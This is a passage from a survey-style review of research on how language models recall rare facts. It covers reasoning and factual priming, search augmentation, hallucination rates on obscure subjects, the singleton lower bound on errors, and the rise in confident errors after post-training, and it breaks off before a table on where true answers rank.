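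| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning whose stated facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filler text alone produced most of the gain that ordinary reasoning did. Writing the filler sentence just once helped less than repeating it, so the benefit didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

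The content of the reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned in its reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and added the remaining facts to the question. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king, but it named the seventh king when given filler text of the same length. The researchers call this effect factual priming and conclude that it accounts for most of the benefit of reasoning when the model gets many attempts and only one has to be right.

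The facts that a model recalls while reasoning can also be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. But when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts in the reasoning were still correct less often.

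This could limit the benefit for very rare facts. A model that can recall little about an obscure writer can probably recall little about the writer's family, books or home town, so it has fewer correct facts to build on. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes a similar limit in an older method, in which a model writes its own background passage before answering. The method clearly helped GPT-3 but did little for smaller models, and accuracy on less popular subjects stayed low.

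Training can make reasoning more useful for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because a model of this size has not stored most of the SimpleQA answers, so better reasoning can't recover them.

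Reasoning can also make recall worse. In Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references, reasoning raised the average quality from 0.05 to 0.11 for Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.17 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.29 to 0.21 for Qwen3 32B. The researchers used different sampling settings with and without reasoning, which may explain part of the drop. Listing ten references also requires a model to recall many details exactly, whereas most of the tests above require a single name or date.

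### How much do the latest models recall?

The best models now answer most of the questions on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a difficult closed-book test covering business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Before Claude Fable 5 joined the ranking in June, the highest was 57%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis. The October version had dropped questions that had become too easy, so the difference between the two scores probably understates the improvement.

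The test also has a net score, from −100 to 100, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54.

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, despite its higher accuracy. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The model that recalls the most therefore does not necessarily give the most reliable answers.

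Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a strong relationship between the size of open models and their accuracy on the test. But the questions are not grouped by frequency, so a score of 68% doesn't show how well a model recalls rare facts. The remaining 32% could include many facts that are common but hard to retrieve.

Scores on SimpleQA Verified are hard to compare over time. On 27 August 2026, the research group Epoch AI added an instruction that discourages models from declining to answer and retired all its earlier scores, according to its page on *SimpleQA Verified*. The instruction can raise the scores of cautious models, since a refusal earns nothing. Epoch AI also suspects that the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw the test questions during training. Such contamination is especially misleading for rare facts, because the test can supply the extra mentions a model needs to learn them.

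### Looking the answer up

Search can make up for a large difference in model size. *When Not to Trust Language Models* added the highest-ranked Wikipedia paragraph from a search system to each PopQA question. With that paragraph, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model beat GPT-3 without search on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without search.

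The reason is that search results are sometimes wrong or irrelevant. The table divides the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered them correctly with and without the retrieved paragraph. The figures in brackets show how often the paragraph contained the answer:

| GPT-3 davinci-003 | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong without search | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

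Search corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. In most of the cases where search did harm, the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer. Questions about popular subjects are more at risk because GPT-3 answers more of them correctly without search. Nearly half the answers stayed wrong, mostly because the search had failed.

Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three paragraphs retrieved by BM25, a search method that matches words. This improved accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all for rare facts. But BM25 was slightly less likely to find the answer when few documents in the training text were relevant, so search reduces the disadvantage of rare facts without removing it.

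The best search method also depends on popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Contriever, a neural search system that compares the meaning of texts, did better than BM25 on PopQA as a whole, but BM25 did better for the least popular subjects. BM25 can easily match an unusual name word for word, while a neural system, like a language model, may have learned little about a name that was rare in its training data.

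Supplying facts from a database doesn't always help either. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) asked models to explain facts about people and places, such as why someone would not need a visa for an event. GPT-5.1 gave a correct explanation for 57.1% of the questions about less popular entities, and for 56.2% when a second system checked and corrected its claims against Wikidata. These questions require a model to combine facts with everyday knowledge, so looking up the facts solves only part of the problem.

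Searching only when the model is unlikely to know the answer can avoid harmful search results. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tests this by using search when the subject's page views fall below a threshold set separately for each relation. In the best version, GPT-3 used Contriever for the less popular subjects and wrote its own background passage for the others. It answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated every question the same way. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half.

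Smaller models gained much less from the rule because they answered so few questions correctly from memory that searching was almost always better. The rule also uses only the subject's popularity and the type of relation, so a model following it could skip the search for a rare fact about a famous person, such as the name of Dante's father-in-law.

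## What do models say when they lack a fact?

When a model has to rely on memory and hasn't stored a fact, it can decline to answer, but it often gives a plausible substitute, such as a wrong birthplace or a scholarly reference that doesn't exist. These errors are usually more common for obscure subjects, but the difference depends on how much the model writes. A model that gives only a few facts about an obscure subject can be as accurate as it is about a famous one.

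### Error rates in longer answers

In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write about the 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models in their RiDiC set, whereas most tests of recall ask for one fact at a time. They ranked the subjects by Wikipedia page views in 2024 and divided each category into a head, a torso and a tail with equal total views. Among the rivers, the Yangtze is in the head and the Yare, in England, is in the tail.

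A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, split each English response into separate claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page. Factual precision is the share of claims that the page supports. The table shows how it changed from head to tail:

| Model | Rivers | Natural disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 → 0.25 | 0.72 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.32 |
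| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.58 → 0.35 |

GPT-5 lost between 18% and 32% of its precision, and the two smaller models lost between 40% and 57%.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since a short page about an obscure river leaves out many details. Braslavski and colleagues therefore repeated the check with pages from a Wikipedia search as extra evidence. GPT-5's gap between head and tail scores roughly halved, from 0.24 to 0.13 for rivers and from 0.25 to 0.14 for disasters. But the gap shrank mainly because the head scores fell, not because the tail scores rose. Passages from the extra pages may have replaced more relevant ones among the five that the checker read, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the unsupported claims about tail subjects were true.

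River lengths are simpler to check because a program can compare the stated number with Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for popular (head) rivers and 99 km for less popular (tail) rivers, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Some of this error may come from mistakes in Wikidata, which listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia gave 156.

### When a model says less

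Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, found a different pattern in a later model, GPT-5.4. They asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as triples. A second language model then judged whether passages from Wikipedia and other web pages supported each triple, which gives the precision. It also judged how many of the facts in those sources the list covered, which they call recall. They compared 600 subjects, grouped by number of Wikidata statements:

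| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 20 to 49 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 50 or more | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular subjects but was less precise about them. DeepSeek V3.2 was more precise about popular subjects, as the RiDiC results would suggest.

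The likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 said less about obscure subjects. The prompt suggested listing 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and instructed models to return an empty list for subjects they didn't know. In RiDiC, by contrast, GPT-5 wrote almost as much about tail subjects as head ones, averaging 27 claims for tail rivers and 30 for head rivers.

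A made-up example shows how this affects precision. Suppose the sources contain 20 facts about an obscure person and 100 about a famous one. A model makes 10 claims about the obscure person, 7 of them correct, and 75 about the famous one, 47 of them correct. Its precision is 70% for the obscure person and 63% for the famous one, and its recall is 35% and 47%, respectively. If the model had to make 28 claims about the obscure person, and only 5 of the 18 extra claims were correct, its precision would fall to 43%.

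Other experiments by Giordano and Razniewski support this explanation by showing that saying less raises precision. Claude Opus 4.6 listed 11 facts per subject with 70.8% precision at low reasoning effort, and 23 with 54.2% precision at high effort. DeepSeek's precision was 55.6% when the prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and one for obscure ones, but 34.1% when it suggested the usual, larger numbers. We are still only inferring from the prompt that GPT-5.4 said less about the obscure subjects in the table.

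DeepSeek received the same prompt, so it probably tended to leave out less. When Giordano and Razniewski asked both models about 100 subjects that don't exist, GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, and DeepSeek produced 1,944 triples about 43 of them.

Another difference is that Giordano and Razniewski included only subjects with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 Wikidata statements, so even their least popular group leaves out most of the long tail. Precision may also fall for famous subjects because the judge saw only ten passages for each triple, which cover a smaller share of what people have written about those subjects. In the main experiment, the evidence contradicted 4.7% of GPT-5.4's triples and neither supported nor contradicted another 28.2%. One minus precision is therefore an upper estimate of the hallucination rate in both studies.

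### Where substitute answers come from

One source of wrong answers is the object that most often appears with the subject. Far more documents pair Dante with Florence than with Ravenna, where he died, so a model that hasn't learned his place of death may answer "Florence". This fits Elazar and colleagues' finding that co-occurrence can push BERT towards a wrong answer as well as a right one. Cheang and colleagues use the term "associated hallucination" for a wrong answer that comes from a learned link to the subject, and "unassociated hallucination" for one without such a link, such as "Portland" for the unknown Brenda Johnston.

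A frequent fact can also crowd out a rarer one that the model has stored. Smith and colleagues cite a proposed "law of knowledge overshadowing", under which frequent knowledge suppresses the retrieval of related but rarer facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a similar effect mathematically. In their account, a prompt activates competing associations, and the more frequent one has an advantage:

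P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ [π(wrong) / π(right)] × [*c*(wrong) / *c*(right)]

Here π is how common each association is in the training text, and *c* is the probability that the model would give the corresponding answer if it followed that association alone. If the misleading association is 50 times as common and the two values of *c* are equal, the wrong answer is about 50 times as likely.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The words "special relativity" are so closely tied to Einstein that a model may choose him despite the "not". However, the formula assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative strength of the two associations. This is a strong assumption, because the prompt contains the detail that should settle the question. Hu and colleagues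 acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can favour the right answer.

The name can suggest an answer. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, one model described Marie-Françoise Plissart, who is Belgian, as French. That is a natural guess from her name, though the error alone doesn't prove that the model used it. Technical terms contain even more clues. A model that has never seen the phrase "levamisole dermatitis" can still define it as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, whether or not doctors recognise such a condition.

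One wrong guess can also lead to others. When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference sources contradicted both claims. Goff taught architecture in Norman, so the two errors fit together and make the answer more convincing than a random mistake would.

When a model can recall almost no relevant facts, it may fill in a template. In Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references, a checking program could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. Eight of the nine works the model listed for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references but used only 62 first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Both models had learned what a reference looks like and which surnames are common,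 but could recall few actual works.

Many invented answers are partly correct. Smith and colleagues found some references that fell between full recall and templates, citing real papers with a wrong year, journal or co-author. These errors are harder to notice than a wholly invented paper because a search for the title finds a real one.

### Does the more famous answer win?

If models simply gave the answer that appeared most often in their training data, they would mistake obscure people for famous ones more often than the reverse. Hu and colleagues tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a detail that ruled one out. The prompt contained only the two names and the description, so the model had to recall the facts needed to choose. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1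 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

Hu and colleagues measured fame by combining each scientist's Wikipedia page views with the length of the page and its number of external links. All eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made errors less often when the wrong candidate was more famous. With high reasoning effort, for example, GPT-5.2 made errors on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of the questions that models got wrong.

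This is good evidence against a simple preference for famous names. Frequency could still mislead the model, because fame could also help it in a way that outweighs any pull towards the famous name. To reject the wrong scientist, the model has to recall that the final detail rules that person out, which is easier if it has learned a lot about that person. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a scientist and a particular award or university. They could not count these links because the models' training text is secret.

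The test also mostly involves facts that the models had stored. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the two facts needed for each question. When GPT-5.2 with high effort chose the wrong scientist, it had both facts right in 53% of cases and both wrong in only 2.7%. The results are therefore better evidence of how models fail to use knowledge than of what they invent when they have none.

### The singleton bound

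Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be inferred from other facts. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well has to make errors of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know".

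The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose ten training examples give Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%, although half of the four people appear only once.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%:

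error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

- *s* is the singleton rate.
- *K* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.
- *N* is the number of training examples.
- δ is the model's miscalibration. It compares two shares: how much of the model's output, and how much of the training text, consists of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*K*. If these are 85% and 80%, δ is 0.05.

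If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 19%. It falls to about 8% with a million examples. With 100,000, it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The proof has four steps:

1. **Use the model as a classifier.** The classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/*K*. Half of its test examples are correct answers drawn as in the training text, and half are random wrong answers.
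2. **Link its mistakes to the model's errors.** If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer with a probability above 1/*K*. If it rejects correct answers, a calibrated model must still put as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Correct answers can take up only a little of that probability, since each gets at most 1/*K*, so the rest goes to wrong answers. The model's error rate is therefore at least twice the classifier's, minus 2/*K* and δ.
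3. **Consider people whose birthdays are missing from the training data.** The data contain no clue to the right date, so on average the classifier does no better than chance on these people. Twice its error rate is then at least the missing mass, the probability that a new example would give one of these missing birthdays.
4. **Estimate the missing mass.** Hide one training example at random. The remaining examples will lack that person's birthday only if the hidden example was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of how often a new example will be about a missing birthday. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

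The term with *N* allows for chance variation in the last two steps.

The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses the missing ones at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, but it answers every question about a singleton correctly and errs only on facts missing from its training data. The theorem therefore uses singletons only to estimate how many facts are missing, and doesn't show that a model must get singletons wrong.

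The theorem also requires that the answers follow no pattern, so that knowing one doesn't help with another. In addition, the training text must contain no errors, new questions must be distributed in the same way as those in the training text, and each fact must have only one wording. Kalai and colleagues argue that real models should do even worse when the last three conditions fail. The first condition matters more, because many real facts do follow patterns. For example, a person's name is a clue to their nationality, but not to their birthday.

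Kalai and Vempala's original version has similar conditions and also assumes that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that follow from it, whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all and how often it must do so. It also points out that the original bound stops being informative once the corpus is large enough, unless all unseen statements are assumed to have the same expected probability.

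The theorem explains only some of the errors models make on rare facts. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once. Their example is scholarly references, since most papers are listed in several places. Yet models often invent references, and BLOOM-176B missed most facts that had about 10 relevant documents. Such errors must have other causes, such as weak learning from a few exposures, limited capacity or failure to retrieve what the model has stored.

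### Escaping the bound by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise abstains also makes none.

Their theorem already allows for "I don't know" answers, so a model can escape the bound only by giving up calibration. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, and a model answers correctly when it has seen a birthday and abstains when it hasn't. It gives every response with certainty, so all of its output is above the threshold. Only 80% of the training text is above it, because the other 20% gives birthdays that the model would never produce. The difference makes δ 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and lowers the bound to about zero.

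Pretraining works against this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the prediction loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled together. If δ isn't zero, a small change in scale would reduce the loss, so a flexible enough model should end pretraining with a small δ. The abstaining model would predict its training text poorly, because people do state the missing birthdays there.

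Further training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right would lose 4 points on average.

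This argument about incentives is a plausible explanation of why hallucinations survive further training, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much their behaviour would change.

### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Abstention on rare facts is hard to measure because someone first has to check whether each answer is correct. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those with no exact match in the more than 2 trillion tokens of Dolma. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and any response that didn't counted as a hallucination.

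The table shows the hallucination rates of several models for invented names of events, places and creative works:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

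Most models did better when asked directly whether the thing existed than when the question assumed it did. Larger models can recall more facts, but here the largest Llama and Qwen models invented answers more often than smaller ones. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate for real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, but only at 0.322 with the rate for concepts that appear at least 500 times. Models also tended to abstain in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had misspelled something.

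The correlation supports using invented concepts to predict which models will abstain on rare ones. It doesn't show that models abstain equally often on both, or how often their answers about rare concepts are wrong. Unlike an answer about an invented festival, which is always false, an answer about an obscure real one may be true. The invented names are also imperfect imitations, since human reviewers found them less specific than the names of rare real things.

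A response that abstains can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that had counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23, or 17% of the 64, contained false information.

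## Does a model's confidence fall when a fact is rare?

A model's confidence usually falls when a fact is rare, but less than its accuracy does, so models tend to be most overconfident about rare facts. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how researchers measure confidence and on the model's training after pretraining.

### Four signs of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

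ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.9, but 45 (75%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.5, and half are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A low ECE doesn't mean confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and has a confidence of 0.3 in every answer has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

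Researchers look for confidence in four places:

- the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer
- agreement among several answers sampled for the same question
- the model's own statement of how sure it is, or whether it can answer at all
- refusal, which suggests that confidence is low

Researchers usually average token probabilities, which can give a higher figure than the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and each of the others a probability of 1. The probability of the whole name is 0.2, but the average is 0.8, and the geometric mean, another common choice, is 0.67. Some of the overconfidence in the studies below may therefore come from the averaging.

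### Subject, answer and pair

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models, none newer than 2024, for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They used the average token probability as the measure of confidence:

| | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), accuracy | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
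| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), confidence | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, confidence | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

ChatGPT's accuracy was 59 points lower for basketball players than for films, while its confidence was only 20 points lower. Films were the most popular of the three groups of subjects, but the groups also differ in the kind of fact, so we can't attribute the whole drop to popularity.

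To separate the effects of popularity within each group, Ni and colleagues used three measures. They counted the Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject, did the same for the model's answer, and counted the Wikipedia pages that mention both. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with confidence after allowing for the other two. The table gives the average across models, first for all answers and then for wrong answers only:

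| Correlation with confidence | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject popularity | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| Answer popularity | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.11 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.05 / −0.03 |

For films and songs, confidence depended mostly on how often the subject and the model's answer appear together. This is partly because right answers tend to have both high counts and high confidence. But the correlation also held among wrong answers, which fits the idea of associated hallucinations, where a strong learned link between the subject and a wrong answer can make the model confident in it. For basketball players, co-occurrence made almost no difference, probably because most players and cities appear together on only a few pages.

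Subject popularity correlated weakly with confidence in all three groups. A model is therefore only slightly less confident when it names the wrong director of an obscure film than when it names the wrong director of a famous one. These results are correlational. Ni and colleagues had no access to the models' training text and used the number of language editions as a rough proxy for frequency, which may make the effects of subject and answer popularity look weaker than they are.

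They also compared three measures of confidence, again averaged across models. For agreement, they sampled up to ten extra answers. For stated confidence, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly. These are the averages for wrong answers:

| Confidence in wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
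| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Agreement gave much lower confidence than token probability, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the best threshold for each measure, agreement classified 76.7% of answers correctly, token probability 77.1%, and stated confidence only 62.9%. Stated confidence partly reflected difficulty, as it was lowest for the harder questions about basketball players, but it was higher for songs than for films.

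### Do models prefer popular options?

When models guess, they may choose famous names for some kinds of facts but not others. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were mostly well-known cities, with articles in a median of 186 language editions, against 75 for the correct cities. Its wrong film directors were much more obscure than the correct ones, with a median of 5 editions against 21.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests for this preference with 12,210 multiple-choice questions. Each question keeps the same right answer across versions, but the popularity of its three wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views, varies. In the baseline version, the wrong options are drawn at random from 20 that GPT-4o wrote. In the "popular trap" version, all three are more popular than the right answer, and in the reverse version, all three are less popular.

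Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular the chosen option was. But accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular chosen options to 0.03 for the most popular.

The design accounts for most of that fall. According to the paper's appendix, these figures come from the popular trap, where a very popular option is almost always wrong. Suppose the four options have popularity scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the last is correct. Even someone who picks at random, with no preference for famous names, will always be wrong when they choose an option above 0.7 and right when they choose one below 0.3. The appendix also gives slightly different figures, in which accuracy is highest for choices of medium popularity (0.57).

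Models were about as confident in choices that were almost always wrong as in choices that were right about half the time, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether these answers were correct.

Comparing accuracy between versions is a fairer test of whether popular options mislead models. Average accuracy was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. A strong preference for famous names should have lowered accuracy in the trap. The paper suggests that very famous wrong options may be easier to rule out because they are less related to the question, which could hide a real preference. The reverse version is also a weak control, since it reuses the baseline options when too few candidates are less popular than the right answer.

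The paper argues that ignorance can't explain all the errors, because models correctly answered the reverse version of about 29% of the questions they got wrong in the trap version. But average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, so models must also have got roughly as many questions right in the trap version and wrong in the reverse.

More capable models show clearer signs of a preference for popular options. On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% in the baseline, 58.7% in the trap version and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The popular wrong options in the trap version lowered these 2025 models' scores by about 6 or 7 points, a moderate effect.

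The paper also proposes a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. The correction raised accuracy in the trap by 32 points, but this is weak evidence that it reduced bias, since always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there. In the baseline, the correction raised accuracy by 7 points.

In a final version, the right answer is "None of the above", which tests whether models will reject every name offered. Models chose it 11% of the time, less often than random guessing would. They chose the most popular name 34% of the time, which leaves an average of about 27% for each of the other two names. The main problem was that models rarely rejected all the names, and their preference for the most popular one was a smaller effect.

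### Confidence after post-training

Base models, which have had only pretraining, are much better calibrated than the assistants that developers make from them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The table shows each figure before and after post-training, with the middle column calculated from their counts:

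| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After post-training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the models were confident more often, including when they were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, to 3 to 10 times its earlier level. The singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues assumes calibration, so it describes base models better than post-trained ones.

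The paper's tables give different counts of confident errors. The Mistral-7B base model makes 97 in one table and 63 in another, and post-training lowers accuracy in the first but raises it in the second. In both tables, every post-trained model makes far more confident errors than its base model, so the finding that errors increase is more reliable than the size of the increase.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' parameters rather than to the chat format of the prompts, but their figures don't support this for every model. The base LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors, while the post-trained version made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it. By subtraction, the changed parameters account for 15% of the increase in LLaMA-3-8B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 51% in Mistral-7B.

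They also followed one LLaMA-3.1-8B model through each stage of its post-training:

1. The base model made 63 confident errors.
2. After training on example responses, it made 258.
3. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, it made 621.
4. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it made 852.

A Mistral-7B model didn't follow this pattern at first. Training on example responses cut its confident errors from 186 to 13, and preference training then raised them to 655. The paper attributes the drop to the model's longer answers after the first of these stages, because the ordinary words in a full sentence are harder to predict and pull the average probability below 0.95.

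They attribute the increase from preference training to its objective, which always rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, even when the model has no knowledge to justify it. When they limited the gap in a long training run with Mistral-7B, confident errors were up to 35% lower than with the standard method.

Sampling again often fails to expose a confident error. At an ordinary level of randomness, Mistral-7B repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 72%. Among confident answers, agreement between samples barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 is chance. Ni and colleagues found better results for agreement, but the findings are compatible. An answer whose tokens all have high probability will usually come up again whether it is right or wrong, so agreement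 can add little once researchers have selected only confident answers.

### Where the true answer ranks

When a model is confidently wrong, the right answer may still be among its leading alternatives. To check, Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors from each of two post-trained models and ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability at the start of the answer. They then looked up the first token of the true answer:

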